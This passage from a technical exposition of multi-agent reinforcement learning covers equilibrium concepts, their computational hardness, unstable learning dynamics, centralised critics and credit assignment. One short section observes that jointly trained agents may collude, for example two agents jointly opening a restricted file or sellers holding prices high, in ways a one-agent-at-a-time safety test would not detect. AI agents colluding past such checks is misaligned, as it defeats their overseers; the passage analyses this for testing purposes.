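where both sums run over all joint actions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so an agent's own instruction reveals nothing about the others'. The mediator can't simply tell both drivers to swerve every time, because each would then stay and earn 7. The best it can do is recommend this half the time, which raises the average to 5.25.

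A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each agent decides *before* hearing its instruction whether to obey or to commit to one fixed action, and obeying must be at least as good on average. The two conditions coincide when each agent has two actions, as in Chicken, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the two drivers choosing a side of the road, who earn 10 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't, can also stop. Stopping always earns 3, and driving past a stopped car earns 4. A mediator recommends "both left", "both right" or "both stop" with equal probability. Obeying earns 7.67 on average, while committing to one side earns 4.67, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who hears "stop" knows the other driver was also told to stop, and would earn 4 instead of 3 by driving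 on.

An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no fixed action would have earned it more on average against the actions the others actually took. When all agents in a repeatedly played one-shot game learn to have no regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often credit such learners with reaching correlated equilibria, which requires a stricter form of no regret. Regret also doesn't account for how the others would have reacted to different actions. Two agents who cooperate for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earn 30 each, but each has a regret of 20 because always defecting would have earned 50 if the other had kept cooperating.

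### Pareto optimality

None of these equilibrium conditions requires the outcome to be good for the agents. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. In Chicken, mutual swerving is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium. It gives each driver 6, while the mediator's plan, which is an equilibrium, gives each driver 5 and is therefore not Pareto-optimal.

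Pareto optimality often rules out too few outcomes. In a zero-sum game every joint policy is Pareto-optimal, and in Chicken the lopsided outcome (7, 2) is too. Designers can add a criterion, such as maximising the sum of the returns or maximising their product. The product favours equal shares. In Chicken both criteria select mutual swerving, which has a sum of 12 and a product of 36, compared with 9 and 14 for (7, 2).

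### The stag hunt and equilibrium selection

Even when all agents prefer the same equilibrium, they may learn a different one. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If a player's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns the player 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hunting stag is better only if p is above 0.75.

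Learners who start by choosing at random have p = 0.5. Stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so both learners shift towards hare, which lowers p and makes stag an even worse choice. Albrecht and colleagues describe this feedback loop for independent Q-learners in a similar game. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. One known failure that Garrido-Merchán lists is that noisy independent learners tend to select this equilibrium.

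Exploration alone can cause the problem. A partner that prefers stag but acts at random on more than half its turns hunts stag less than 75% of the time, so hare is the best response to it. Stag is riskier in larger groups. If ten hunters must all take part and each independently hunts stag with probability p, the chance that the other nine all do so is p⁹. Hunting stag is the better choice only if p⁹ is above 0.75, which requires p to be above about 97%.

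An algorithm can avoid this trap if it can assume that all agents prefer the same equilibrium. Pareto actor-critic, which Albrecht and colleagues cover, uses this assumption. The assumption doesn't hold in Chicken, where each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

An equilibrium guarantees only that no *single* agent gains by deviating. Suppose three agents each hold one key to a restricted file, opening it takes two keys, and any two agents who open it both gain. Leaving the file locked is still a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can open it alone. A safety test that retrains one agent at a time, with the others fixed, would find no incentive to open the file.

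Effects on outsiders don't count either. The payoff table for two sellers has no entry for their customers. When the sellers meet repeatedly, high prices can be both an equilibrium and Pareto-optimal for the sellers. To judge whether a trained group is safe, an analyst therefore has to check whether it reached an equilibrium, which one it reached, and whom that equilibrium affects.

### How hard equilibria are to find

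| | One-shot game | Discounted Markov game |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimax value, two agents, zero-sum** | Polynomial | Polynomial to approximate, for a fixed γ |
| **Nash equilibrium, any rewards** | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| **Coarse correlated equilibrium** | Polynomial | PPAD-hard if stationary, polynomial if policies may vary with time |

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical one involves a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one way in and one way out. Given a junction where a street begins, the task is to find another junction where a street begins or ends. One must exist, but a description whose length is polynomial in k can define a network with 2ᵏ junctions, so following the street could take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even for two agents in a one-shot game, and nobody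 knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

In one-shot games, correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities π(a) of joint actions, so linear programming can find one. A Nash equilibrium also requires π(a) to be a product of separate probabilities for each agent, which makes the problem nonlinear.

Accepting an approximate Nash equilibrium makes computation easier only to a point. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm for two agents guarantees an ε of about 0.31, according to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that below some constant ε the problem takes quasi-polynomial time, assuming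 that the street problem takes nearly exponential time. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues proved that for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of agents at which no polynomial-time algorithm works. An ε of 1 is trivial, since no agent can gain more than that. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for logical formulas. Deng and colleagues point out that these results don't directly contradict the version for PPAD, which already allows for speedups of that size.

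Coarse correlated equilibria become hard to find once a game has states. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that finding even an approximate stationary one is PPAD-hard for two agents who take turns. When only one agent's action matters in each state, a mediator has nothing to coordinate, so the problem becomes finding a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem stays hard when one agent controls all the transitions and both affect the rewards. The mediator's signals do matter in that case, so the equivalence with Nash equilibrium is not the only cause of hardness. Both papers relied on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture to rule out efficient approximation to a constant accuracy for equilibria that hold only on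 average over the starting states. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of this conjecture.

The difficulty disappears if policies may change with the time step. An algorithm can then cut the game off where discounting has made later rewards negligible, solve the last step as a one-shot game, and work backwards. This method does not work for stationary policies, which must be the same at every step, so the last step cannot be solved separately.

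### Learning without listing every joint action

Working backwards requires the transition probabilities. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, gave an algorithm that learns from experience instead. For every state and time step, each agent stores one value and a probability for each of its own actions. The values start at the highest possible level, which encourages exploration. After each move, the agent does two things:

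1. It shifts the state's value towards the reward plus the value of the next state, with a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.
2. It passes the result to a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among a few options, which adjusts the action probabilities for that state and time step.

The bandit algorithm keeps regret low even if the payoffs change arbitrarily, so its guarantee survives the other agents' learning.

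V-learning reaches an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes that grows as H⁵SA/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. Earlier methods needed a number of episodes proportional to the product of all the agents' action counts. With ten agents and ten actions each, that factor drops from ten billion to ten. The same procedure finds a Nash equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games. With a stricter bandit algorithm it also finds correlated equilibria, but the number of episodes grows by another factor of A.

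Jin and colleagues have the agents replay a random mixture of their policies from training. The agents need a shared random seed to select matching policies, so they cannot run them independently. The seed replaces the mediator, so in games with more than two agents or mixed motives, the guarantee depends on one message before play begins. V-learning also stores a separate entry for every state. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends it to function approximation, which replaces the table with a parameterised function, and produces policies that depend only on the current state and time step.

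### Markov potential games

In some games, agents can reach a Nash equilibrium by improving their own policies separately. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

If agents take turns improving their own returns, the potential Φ rises every time, so they can't cycle. A joint policy at which no agent can raise Φ alone is a Nash equilibrium. When all agents share a reward, Φ is their common return. Matching pennies has no potential, because the losing agent can always gain by switching, so Φ would have to rise forever.

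A higher potential doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome for the agents. In the stag hunt, Φ can be 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so the worse equilibrium has the higher potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ is highest at mutual defection. Convergence in a potential game therefore guarantees stability, but all the agents may be worse off than they could have been.

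The 2026 result by Jordan and Kamgarpour extends independent learning in these games to agents that can't see the full state. Each agent acts only on a window of its most recent observations and actions. This works if old information fades, meaning that when two different beliefs about the state receive the same new action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 20%, only about 1% of the original distance is left after 20 steps. Treating the windows as states gives a Markov game that almost has a potential, and its approximate equilibria are also approximate equilibria of the original game.

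In Jordan and Kamgarpour's simulations, which included a game of sending data over a shared channel, the learners converged, and longer windows brought them closer to an equilibrium of the original game. Their result requires each agent to have its own part of the state, so it does not cover the tiger problem, where both agents listen for the same tiger and either can make it move by opening a door.

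## Why learning against other learners is unstable

In many games, learning agents may never settle, because each agent's improvement changes the problem the others are trying to solve. In a Markov potential game, however, agents can reach an equilibrium by improving their own policies one at a time.

### A moving environment

Suppose agent i is an independent learner, so it treats the other agents as part of the environment. Write π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. The transition probabilities and rewards that agent i experiences are averages over those choices:

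Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over a₋ᵢ. The game's own T and Rᵢ stay the same throughout training, but the weights π₋ᵢ change whenever another agent updates its policy, so Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ change too.

The two gathering robots have an empty cell between them, and each is equally likely to get there first if both move. If robot 2 moves in with probability q, robot 1's move succeeds with probability 1 − q/2. When robot 2 raises q from 0.2 to 0.8, robot 1's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.6, although the grid has not changed.

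The convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover learning against other learners. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) assumes that the average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. The proof treats the agent's experience as a growing deck of cards, one for each step, and shows that an artificial process that replays these cards comes to match the real environment as the deck grows. When the other agents are also learning, the early cards come from a different environment than the late ones, so there is no single environment for the process to match.

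The proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, which makes it harder for a learner to keep up with a changing partner. A rate of 1/n on the nth attempt satisfies the requirement and makes the estimate a plain average of all past attempts. If robot 2 uses q = 0.2 for robot 1's first 1,000 attempts and q = 0.8 for the next 1,000, robot 1 will then estimate its chance of success at about 75% when it is 60%. A constant learning rate follows the change faster, but the estimate keeps fluctuating.

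Learning can still succeed without the proof. Albrecht and colleagues summarise a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of independent Q-learners that take infinitely small learning steps in two-agent, two-action games. The analysis predicts convergence to a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners can behave chaotically and get higher rewards on average than at the equilibrium.

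Many algorithms add a further problem by storing past steps in a replay buffer and training on them repeatedly. This is safe for a lone agent, because old records still represent its environment fairly. But in Robot 1's records from when q was 0.2, its move succeeds nine times in ten. Once q has changed, further training on those records moves the robot's estimate closer to a value that is no longer correct.

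### Two learners going round in circles

Matching pennies shows how learners can fail to converge even when they know their exact gradients. Let x be agent 1's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let y be the same difference for agent 2. Agent 1's average payoff is then xy and agent 2's is −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both agents show heads half the time.

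Suppose both agents follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1:

x ← x + 0.1y  y ← y − 0.1x

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²). The squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step from any starting point, so after 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times its initial value.

Extragradient modifies the update rule by having the agents first take a trial step. They then compute their gradients at the trial point and apply them from the original point. If agent 1 starts by showing heads 60% of the time and agent 2 plays at even odds, then x = 0.2 and y = 0. The trial step leads to (0.2, −0.02). The gradients there are −0.02 for agent 1 and −0.2 for agent 2, so the real step leads to (0.198, −0.02). The squared distance from (0, 0) shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 per step, and after 100 steps the distance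 is about 0.61 times its starting value.

| Steps | Distance with plain gradients | Distance with extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.199 |
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.122 |
| 300 | 0.890 | 0.045 |

With plain gradients, one of the agents shows the same side every time after about 330 steps.

Looking ahead helps because the combined gradient turns as the agents move. This gradient, (y, −x), is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the equilibrium. Following it continuously would take the agents round in a circle, but each straight step takes them slightly outside it. At the trial point, the gradient has turned a little further round. A step from the original point using that gradient has an inward component of 1% of the distance to the equilibrium, which is twice the outward error of a plain step.

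A smaller step size reduces the outward error without removing it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the agents circle at a constant distance. Garrido-Merchán attributes the rotation to the agents following gradients of different objectives. An agent that keeps increasing a single objective can't return to where it started, because the objective's value there would have to be higher than before.

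Extragradient requires both agents to take trial steps together, then evaluate their gradients against each other's trial policies. Garrido-Merchán also describes an optimistic variant that avoids the extra evaluation by reusing the previous gradient. Both methods converge in two-agent zero-sum games and in a wider class called monotone games, but not in games generally.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

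Two theorems limit how much a better learning rule could help. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled rules, which let an agent respond to its own payoffs and to everyone's current policies, but not to the other agents' payoffs. Most independent learners are uncoupled, since an agent rarely knows the others' payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell studied learning rules that are smooth differential equations in the current policies, with no randomness and no other memory. They proved that no such rule converges to equilibrium in every game of certain families, even though each game has exactly one equilibrium. The theorem also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die away exponentially. Making the agents more rational doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on whether they try to improve their payoffs.

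In one example, three agents have two actions each. Agent 1 wants to do the opposite of agent 2, agent 2 the opposite of agent 3, and agent 3 the opposite of agent 1. At the only equilibrium, each agent chooses either action with probability 0.5. A small change to agent 3's payoffs moves agent 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.52 and leaves the other two at 0.5. Under a learning rule that converges, the agents must stop adjusting at this new equilibrium. But agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule it must also stop adjusting at 0.52 in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5.

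Agent 1 therefore never corrects its own small deviations directly, and the same argument applies to the other two agents. The matrix that describes small deviations has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as a stable equilibrium would require.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can still reach correlated equilibria in general, and Nash equilibria in special families such as two-agent zero-sum games, where an agent's own payoffs reveal the other's. Their *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one without randomised policies. However, the agents find it by a kind of search, and the result gives no bound on how long that search will take.

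The other theorem applies even if the agents know everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that for some games no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The current joint policy determines the next one, continuously and without randomness.
- The agents never move away from a Nash equilibrium.
- Some continuous measure of progress falls at every step until the agents reach an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

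In one game for two agents with three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed steadily down to that loop, the space of all joint policies would have a hole in the middle, as the loop does. The space has no holes, so not every starting point can flow to the loop in this way.

This game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact numerical coincidences between payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for any of these Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by computing an equilibrium in advance and moving directly toward it. This rule is useless as a learning method because computing the equilibrium is the hard part. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a family of games that doesn't rely on such coincidences, but only for rules that leave play unchanged at every approximate equilibrium. Their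 2022 preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, reports this result for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Whether a practical rule exists for non-degenerate games is still open. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that a rule that converges in every game and takes polynomial time per step would imply P = PPAD, and so a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. The known hardness results don't settle this, because such a rule could still need exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

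Neither theorem strictly applies to training with neural networks, which uses random samples and keeps some memory. But they do show that no gradient method, however carefully designed, will converge in every game.

### What no-regret learning still guarantees

No-regret learners avoid these limits because they have a weaker goal. One such algorithm, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable step size, its average regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/√T, whatever the other agents do. Groups of no-regret learners can therefore still approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in repeated one-shot games.

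But the guarantee applies to averages over the whole run. Garrido-Merchán simulated two multiplicative-weights learners playing rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium. After 2,000 rounds, agent 1's probability of playing rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, and a standard measure of the pair's distance from equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.2. Their average policies still approached the equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* cites results showing that such averages can converge even while play cycles or becomes chaotic.

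If a developer deploys the final policy from such a run, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover it. The reward curve can stay flat while both policies keep changing, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Measuring exploitability would, but that requires computing or training a best response.

### Remedies and their assumptions

WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which Bowling and Veloso introduced in 2002, is one of several attempts to make independent learners more stable. It varies the learning rate so that an agent takes small steps when it is earning more than some reference level and large steps when it is earning less.

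In matching pennies the reference is 0, the equilibrium payoff. Agent 1 is winning when x and y have the same sign. Its gradient then pushes it further from even odds, so small steps limit how far it moves away. Agent 2 is then losing, and its gradient pushes it back towards even odds, so large steps help. The pair spirals inwards whichever agent is winning. The convergence proof covers only one-shot games with two agents and two actions, and it assumes that each agent knows its equilibrium payoff. Practical versions therefore use the agent's average past policy as the reference.

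Hysteretic learners use two learning rates, a large one when a result is better than expected and a small one when it is worse. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. An ordinary learner with a random partner values stag at 2. A hysteretic learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 values it at about 3.6 and keeps hunting stag. Lenient learners get a similar effect by ignoring many of the low rewards they receive early in training.

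Both methods assume that the agents share a goal and that bad results come from a partner's exploration. If chance alone decided between the 4 and the 0, the hysteretic learner would still value the gamble at 3.6 and wrongly prefer it to a guaranteed 3. In Chicken, against a driver who chooses at random, it would value staying on course at 6.4 and swerving at 5.6, while the true averages are 3.5 and 4. Two such drivers would keep crashing until their slow downward updates brought the value of staying on course below that of swerving.

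One way to correct for stale replay data is to weight each record by the partner's current probability of taking the recorded action, divided by its probability when the agent stored the record. If robot 2 has raised q from 0.2 to 0.8, records in which it moved get a weight of 4 and records in which it stayed put get a weight of 0.25. Robot 1's estimate is then 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.6, which is correct. This requires the agent to know its partner's old and new action probabilities. With several partners the weights multiply, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

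### Centralised critics and MADDPG

Developers who train all the agents themselves can use information during training that the agents won't have afterwards. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). In one common form, each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of the actor's actions. The actor receives only its own agent's observations, while the critic receives every agent's observations and may also receive their actions. Developers discard the critic after training.

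MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each agent i an actor μᵢ(oᵢ) that outputs one definite action, and a critic Qᵢ(o, a) that takes the observations and actions of all agents. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of every network, called a target network. Training repeats these steps:

1. All agents act, with some added noise for exploration. The buffer stores their observations, actions, rewards and next observations together.
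2. The algorithm draws a batch of records. For each one, every agent's target actor chooses an action a′ⱼ from its next observation o′ⱼ.
3. Agent i's target critic values these choices, which gives the training target yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(o′, a′), or just rᵢ if the episode ended.
4. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the squared gap between Qᵢ(o, a) and yᵢ.
5. It replaces agent i's recorded action with μᵢ(oᵢ), leaves the others' actions as they were, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises Qᵢ.
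6. It moves the target networks a little way towards the current ones.

The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for steps 2 and 3. These steps matter most for stability because they replace the old policies' next moves with up-to-date ones. The critic also has the advantage of a joint-action learner, because what it learns about the immediate result of a combination of moves, such as both robots moving, holds for any q.

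Garrido-Merchán warns that giving the critic every agent's action removes only part of the non-stationarity. The critic no longer has to average over the partners' current actions, but the value of a joint action also depends on what all the agents do afterwards, and their policies are still changing.

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that CTDE methods usually assume a fixed set of agents, often work poorly when the group changes after training, and need larger critics as the group grows. They also call these methods fundamentally unsuited to competition. That is too strong for MADDPG, because it trains a separate critic for each agent on that agent's own reward. In practice, though, real competitors won't share the observations these critics need for training.

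### Why PPO did well anyway

Independent learning has few guarantees, yet it has often performed well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method that discourages large changes in one update. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one through the ratio r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o), and maximises the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action did than the critic expected, and "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and did well brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6.

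In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs PPO with a critic that receives only that agent's observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic receives the global state or all agents' observations. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO could match or beat leading centralised methods on a set of cooperative StarCraft battles. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported strong results for MAPPO on several cooperative benchmarks.

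PPO's design may explain this. Each agent changes its policy slowly, so its partners' environment changes slowly too. PPO also trains on recent experience, which avoids most of the stale-data problem. The benchmarks also had shared rewards, so the agents were optimizing the same objective and had no reason to keep countering each other's strategies. Small policy changes offer less protection in large groups because the changes compound. If ten agents each raise the probability of an action by 20%, the probability that they all take those actions together rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

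Recent evidence on centralised critics is mixed. The main argument for them is that they reduce noise. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that other agents' actions add randomness to an agent's gradient estimate, and that a critic given those actions can average some of it out. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested centralised critics in teams where the developer controls only some members. Across a range of tasks, critics that were also given the histories of the uncontrolled teammates did as well as or better than critics that weren't.

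*TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, reports that IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, although both did well in most. The paper suggests that a centralised critic can generalise poorly or give misleading values, depending on what the agents can see and what extra information the critic gets. IPPO can also be more realistic. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the power sector under Europe's carbon market, notes that IPPO doesn't require competitors to share information and that its networks don't grow with the number of agents. However, IPPO offers no protection against credit-assignment problems.

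Therefore, neither IPPO nor MAPPO is better on every task. A centralised critic is most likely to help when partners' actions or private information explain much of the variation in rewards, and developers have to test whether that holds for their task.

### Testing against frozen partners

Developers often test a trained policy against partners with fixed policies. This measures performance under only one Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ, and both can change once the partners adapt to the policy. Littman's Q-learners in soccer did fine against a random opponent but lost to one that had learned to exploit them. The same happens to an agent that favours heads in matching pennies.

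The harm may also fall on others. Suppose that human drivers play Chicken at its randomised equilibrium, staying on course one time in three, so that they crash in 1/9 (11%) of their encounters. A company introduces automated cars that always swerve. In tests against these drivers, the cars never crash. Now suppose that the cars make up 80% of the traffic and drivers can't tell them from other cars. A driver who always stays on course earns at least 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 on average. If the other drivers do the same, swerving would earn only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Staying on course is therefore each driver's best response. Once all the drivers have learned this, they crash every time they meet each other, which is 20% of their encounters, while the automated cars still never crash.

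To detect this, the company would have to let the drivers adapt to its cars during the test and then count crashes among all the vehicles on the road.

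## Credit assignment: who earned the team's reward

Agents that share one reward have the same goal, but the reward doesn't show whether any one agent's action helped. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each agent's actions contributed. It affects any team that learns from a single score, including teams of language models.

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the credit assignment problem with the three gathering robots. All three try to collect an item at the same moment. Two succeed together, the third fails because it isn't strong enough, and all three receive a reward of 1. The third robot's learning algorithm then makes the useless attempt and the moves that led to it more likely in future.

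### Why the noise grows with the team

Such accidents average out over many attempts, but a larger team needs more attempts. Suppose each robot chooses between two aisles on every trip. It finds an item 60% of the time in the better aisle and 40% of the time in the worse one, and the team's reward is the total number of items found. Choosing the better aisle raises the expected reward by 0.2, regardless of team size. The robot's own luck adds a variance of 0.24 to the reward, and each teammate that finds an item half the time adds another 0.25.

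For the gap of 0.2 to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), the robot has to try each aisle about this many times:

| Team size | Trips per aisle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 10 | 498 |
| 100 | 4,998 |

This is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the teammates aren't learning too.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

One remedy is to calculate a separate reward for each agent from the team's reward. Suppose three agents stand around a crate, and the team receives 10 if at least two of them lift and 0 otherwise.

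An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken some default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (cᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Here the default is not lifting. If all three agents lift, the team would still have received 10 if any one of them had not, so each has a difference reward of 0. If exactly two lift, the team would have received nothing if either had not, so each lifter's difference reward is 10.

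The Shapley value, from the theory of coalitions, is instead based on agents joining the team one at a time. It is the average amount an agent adds to the reward when it joins, taken over every possible order. With three lifters, the second to join always raises the reward from 0 to 10. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 10 × 2/6 ≈ 3.33.

| Number of lifters | Team reward | Difference reward per lifter | Shapley value per lifter |
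|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Three | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |

An agent that doesn't lift gets 0 in every case. The Shapley values always add up to the team's reward, whereas the difference rewards add up to 20 with two lifters and 0 with three. Difference rewards are therefore a poor way to divide a payment, but they are better for learning. The second term of Dᵢ doesn't depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

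Shapley values don't have this property. Suppose each lifter also uses energy that reduces the team's reward by 1, so that the team earns 8 with two lifters and 7 with three. An agent that joins two others has a difference reward of −1 and learns to stay out. Its Shapley value is 7/3 if it joins and 0 if it stays out, so an agent that learns from Shapley values will join and lower the team's reward. Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes more computation, because it requires the reward of every subset of agents. With 20 agents there are over a million subsets, while difference rewards need only 20 extra evaluations.

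Even those evaluations require a known reward function or a simulator that can replay the same moment with one action changed. The default action can also be hard to choose. A soldier that stands still in a battle may well get shot, so "do nothing" is not a neutral comparison.

### COMA's counterfactual advantage

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) avoid both requirements. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, start from the difference reward and make two changes. They replace the immediate reward with the long-run value Q(s, a) from a centralised critic. They also replace the default action with an average over everything the agent might have done under its current policy:

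Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum is over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose an agent lifts half the time. If exactly one teammate lifts, the second term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so lifting has an advantage of 5 and not lifting has an advantage of −5. If both teammates lift, the team gets 10 whatever the agent does, so its advantage is 0 either way. A learner that used the raw reward of 10 would instead reinforce whichever action it took.

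Subtracting this baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. Call the second term b. It doesn't depend on the action agent i actually took, so its average contribution to the policy gradient is

b Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second that probabilities always add up to 1.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of agent i. This keeps the critic practical because it doesn't need one output for each joint action. For the three gathering robots with six actions each, it has 6 outputs instead of 216.

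Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles between equal teams. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as that unit could shoot, and all agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. These are the average win rates over 35 training runs, next to a simple scripted rule that runs forward and attacks one enemy at a time:

| Units per side | Scripted rule | Best independent learner | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
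|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35% | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 66% | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 70% | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63% | 27% | 39% | 47% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 percentage points. The smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. On three of the four maps, the central critic made a bigger difference than the baseline. With mixed units, the scripted rule beat every learner's average.

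COMA's central idea has held up better than the algorithm itself. Albrecht and colleagues cite later studies that found high variance in the baseline and inconsistent value estimates, which can make training unstable. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also calls the original critic incorrect because it is based on the state alone. In the tiger problem, for example, the state includes the tiger's location but not what the agents have heard. A state-based critic therefore gives listening the same value whether or not the agents are about to open the right door. To distinguish these cases, the critic also needs the agents' histories.

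### Splitting the value function

COMA needs a policy network as well as a critic, because an agent can't use Q(s, a) to choose an action unless it knows the others' actions. Value factorisation removes the need for a policy network. It builds a joint value Q_tot out of one function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) per agent, and each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. Qᵢ is usually called a utility, because it doesn't have to estimate a return.

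For this to work, the agents' separate choices must add up to the best joint action. This is the individual-global-max (IGM) condition:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

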